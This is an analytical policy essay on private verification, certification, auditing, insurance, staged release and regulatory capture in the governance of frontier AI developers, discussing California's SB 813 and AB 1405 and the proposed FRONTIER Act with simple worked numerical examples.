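Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical ability to write good AI rules, and that leaving standards to industry lets private companies decide questions of value that the public should decide. (Clark works at Anthropic.) They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Competition would give the regulators a reason to invest in better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and audits its AI systems. A regulator licensed in several countries could also serve a developer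 in all of them.

Their examples of outcomes include the rate of fraudulent transactions a bank approves and the rate of accidents among self-driving cars. A government can measure these rates and withdraw the licence of a private regulator whose clients do badly. Catastrophes are much harder to use for judging private regulators.

Suppose a good verifier holds each client's risk of catastrophe to 1% a year, a careless one allows 3%, and each has five clients. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 60% under the good verifier and 22% under the careless one. If a government initially thought it equally likely that it had licensed either kind, then after ten years without a catastrophe there would still be about a one-in-four chance that its verifier was careless. It would have to judge the verifier by its methods instead of its results, which requires the expertise that governments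 were assumed to lack.

Competition among verifiers can also work against the public. A verifier that decides what a developer may do is like the intermediary in Dessein's model, whose aims lie between the principal's and the agent's. If developers can choose their verifier, a biased developer has reason to pick the most lenient one, so the quality of the worst licensed verifier matters more than the average.

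In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes voluntary certification of AI developers by licensed private bodies. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that courts would otherwise make AI policy slowly and unpredictably, one lawsuit at a time, whereas private bodies could update their standards as the technology changed.

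The drawback is that liability is one reason a developer counts harm to others. In the release example, where a catastrophe does harm of 100 and a release brings a benefit of 1, suppose a developer counts 55% of the harm, with 25 of those percentage points due to fear of lawsuits. Giving it discretion is worth 0.03 to the public. If certification removed all of that fear, the developer would count only 30% of the harm, and discretion would be worth −0.44. The certifier would have to stop enough bad releases to make up the difference. Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so the real loss of incentive would be smaller.

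### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as a bill much like Ball's proposal, but legislators rewrote it more than once, so accounts of it conflict. In the 2025 version that the law firm Pillsbury describes, certification by an approved private organization would have given developers a defence against some civil claims. By June 2026, the bill had become a plan for a seven-member state commission that would write standards for AI auditors.

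The final law contains neither the defence nor the commission. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

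A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it passed on the same day. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of how companies comply with state AI law. They may not take a job with a client during the audit, or audit a company if they have an interest that would impair their independence. An earlier draft would have banned them from working for the client for a year after the audit, but the official digest of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register.

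The two laws create a supply of auditors without much demand for them. The Assembly committee counted several bills that had tried to require AI audits, including an early draft of the state's frontier AI law, but by July 2026 none had become law with that requirement. Business groups opposed an early version of AB 1405 partly because they thought the AI auditing profession barely existed. The new laws weaken that objection to future bills requiring audits.

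Until then, the developers with the most to hide can decline certification. A voluntary certificate still puts some pressure on them, because customers may wonder why a company doesn't have one when it could easily have got it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make verification compulsory for the biggest companies. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A licensed verification organization would assess whether each developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. Somewhat smaller developers would still need a framework and an annual audit of whether they followed it.

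Unlike the Illinois audits, these assessments would cover whether the framework is strict enough. The bill counts mitigation as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In the release example, that means approving a model only if its probability of catastrophe is below 1%, which is the public's threshold. But no outsider can check that judgement against a record, and an optimistic developer can dispute the estimate of benefits as well as the estimate of risk.

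King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that also sponsored SB 813, likes that the bill holds both verifiers and developers to one public standard. OpenAI has endorsed it too, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill does more than California to make verifiers careful. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report what they find, but it may also lead them to recommend long lists of fixes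 to protect themselves. The Under Secretary would also have to notice that a model was inadequately safe before it caused a catastrophe, which requires the same kind of independent judgement that the verifier was hired to make.

The bill's prospects are poor for now. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. At the end of that month, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of Trahan's revised version was not yet public. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

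### Who chooses and pays the verifier?

Critics of private verifiers usually object that a company won't hire one that gives it bad reports. California's law lets a verification organization accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier that expects to be replaced after a critical report has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

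The best test of this objection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the existing system of picking and paying their own auditors.

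In the other half, the researchers made several changes at once. The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some factories soon after the audit. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported honestly on the factories assigned to them but still produced false readings for the ones that hired them. This is strong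 evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

Factories with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Regulators were most likely to punish extreme violations, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. This matters for AI because the repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy. While an engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, a second AI evaluator can check logs and rerun a test but can't remeasure the overall risk of a catastrophe. There are also few qualified AI evaluators, so a regulator that assigned them at random might send a biology specialist to examine a model's ability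 to attack networks.

Central payment seems easier to adopt. A regulator could charge every large developer a levy and pay the evaluators itself. According to the Assembly committee's summary, Anthropic's policy proposals include government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. They would also let evaluators publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. SB 813 doesn't provide for such a fund, and the summary of AB 1405 doesn't include one.

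### Making insurers do the checking

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to find out how risky a developer is, because it pays if something goes wrong. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues that AI developers should have to insure against the worst accidents, as nuclear operators do. He expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter regulation.

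In the release example, suppose the law makes the developer with assets of 25 buy cover for another 55, and the premium rises in proportion to the true risk. The developer then takes 80% of the harm into account, and the value of discretion to the public rises from −0.8 to 0.094. But if the insurer can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, it has to charge the same premium for both. The developer still has only its own 25 at stake when it decides on a release, so the cover compensates some victims without improving the decision.

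Insurers also limit what they will pay, so they have no more reason than the developer to prevent losses beyond that limit. American nuclear operators carry about $500 million of insurance for each site and share further losses up to a total of roughly $16 billion. That total would be less than 0.2% of the $10 trillion of harm from a pandemic that killed a million people. One flaw in a widely used model could also lead to claims from thousands of clients at once, and insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

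Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests that courts could get around this limit by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes. If such a near miss is ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cause 75 more in harm than the developer could pay, a charge of 7.5 for each near miss would make up the difference. The court would need a reasonable estimate of that ratio. The charge would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would work only for accidents that outsiders were likely to hear about.

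### Releasing in stages

Insurance and liability both rely on the developer's own view of the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a trial release that relies on the regulator's view instead, because no single charge suits developers with different beliefs and the regulator can't tell which developers hold which beliefs.

For example, if the harm is 100, a charge of 100 is right for a developer that judges risks correctly, but a developer that estimates every risk at half its true level needs a charge of 200. If the regulator charged every developer 200, the first would hold back any model with a risk above 0.5%, although the public would gain from releases with risks up to 1%.

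A trial can be very valuable. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing the catastrophe if released to everyone. An immediate full release has an expected value of −2. If the harm shrinks in proportion to the number of users, a trial with 2% of them has an expected value of −0.04. If the trial always revealed the danger, the regulator could then release the safe models and stop the dangerous ones, for a total expected value of about 0.91, including the trial.

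However, if the trial detects fewer than about two-thirds of dangerous models, a clean result leaves the risk above 1% and the regulator should still refuse. The regulator also needs access to the incident records, because the developer runs the trial and sees the problems first.

The harm may not shrink with the number of users either. One user who gets real help with a pathogen could cause a pandemic, and a random 2% of a large customer base would probably include someone who wanted to try. Choosing the first users for their trustworthiness, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, is safer but reveals less about misuse, though it can still reveal whether the model itself behaves in ways nobody intended.

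### Letting developers choose their regime

A regulator that can't tell careful developers from careless ones might offer them two options and learn from their choices. A developer could give inspectors full access and let the regulator refuse unsafe releases, in return for lighter duties and no strict liability. Or it could keep its secrets and accept strict liability, paying for any harm it caused even if it had not been negligent.

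In the release example, suppose openness places a burden of 0.3 on the developer, and the inspectors learn each model's risk and refuse any model with a risk above 1%. The developer cares only about its own gains and payments. The table shows its expected gain from each option, where keeping the model in-house gives it 0.

| Probability of catastrophe | Openness | Strict liability, developer can pay 100 | Strict liability, developer can pay only 25 |
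|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.8% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2% | −0.3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A developer that can pay for all the harm makes the right choice for each model. It accepts strict liability for the safest one, opens the middling one to inspectors and keeps the dangerous one in-house. A developer that can pay only 25 chooses strict liability for all three, and so releases even the dangerous one. Because it never chooses inspection, the regulator can't infer from its choice how safe a model is.

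So the menu works only if developers fear liability in proportion to the real risk. Compulsory insurance could restore the sorting if premiums followed that risk, but for the largest catastrophes they probably wouldn't. The menu can also fail if developers are too optimistic. A developer that could pay for all the harm it caused, but estimated every risk at half its true size, would prefer liability for a model with a 1.5% risk if it knew the inspectors would refuse the release.

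A menu could work reasonably well for harms that developers can pay for, such as most break-ins and data losses. For harms they can't pay for, the regulator would have to require openness.

### What if the regulator is captured or ignorant?

Every one of these proposals needs a competent public body, whether to write a minimum, license verifiers or judge a trial. But regulators may know too little to write good rules, or may serve the industry they regulate, and a rigid rule from such a regulator could be worse than none. In the uniform model, a fixed rule that is wrong by 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.123, compared with 0.083 for a correctly placed rule. Full discretion is then better than the fixed rule for any bias up to 0.35, instead of up to 0.29.

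In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed capture as a problem of hidden information. A legislature relies on an agency to find out how efficient a firm is. The agency sometimes obtains proof, and the firm may reward the agency for concealing it. The more the firm would gain from the legislature's ignorance, the more it will offer. Laffont and Tirole found that the legislature should respond by making the firm's profit depend less on what the agency reports.

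On this argument, the danger of capture is a reason to give the regulator less discretion, but only a weak reason to give the firm more. An official who approves each release can grant a valuable favour every time, whereas a published minimum that applies to everyone creates fewer opportunities for favours. Companies can still lobby over the minimum, as American banks did over their capital rules, but rivals and critics can see the result.

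Mistakes also do less harm under a minimum with freedom above it than under an exact rule. If an ignorant regulator facing a bias of 0.3 sets the cap at 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.7, its loss is 0.069 or 0.063, which is still less than under a perfectly placed fixed rule. If a captured regulator sets the cap so high that it never binds, the developer has as much discretion as it would without a regulator, although the public may wrongly believe that someone is in control.

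This reply is weaker if a leading developer captures the regulator to keep rivals out. A cap of 0.2 has a loss of 0.173, about twice that of the best fixed rule. The FRONTIER Act guards against one form of such capture. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, and so could not extend it to smaller competitors. But the same clause would let a captured official exempt some of the companies that most need watching, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.
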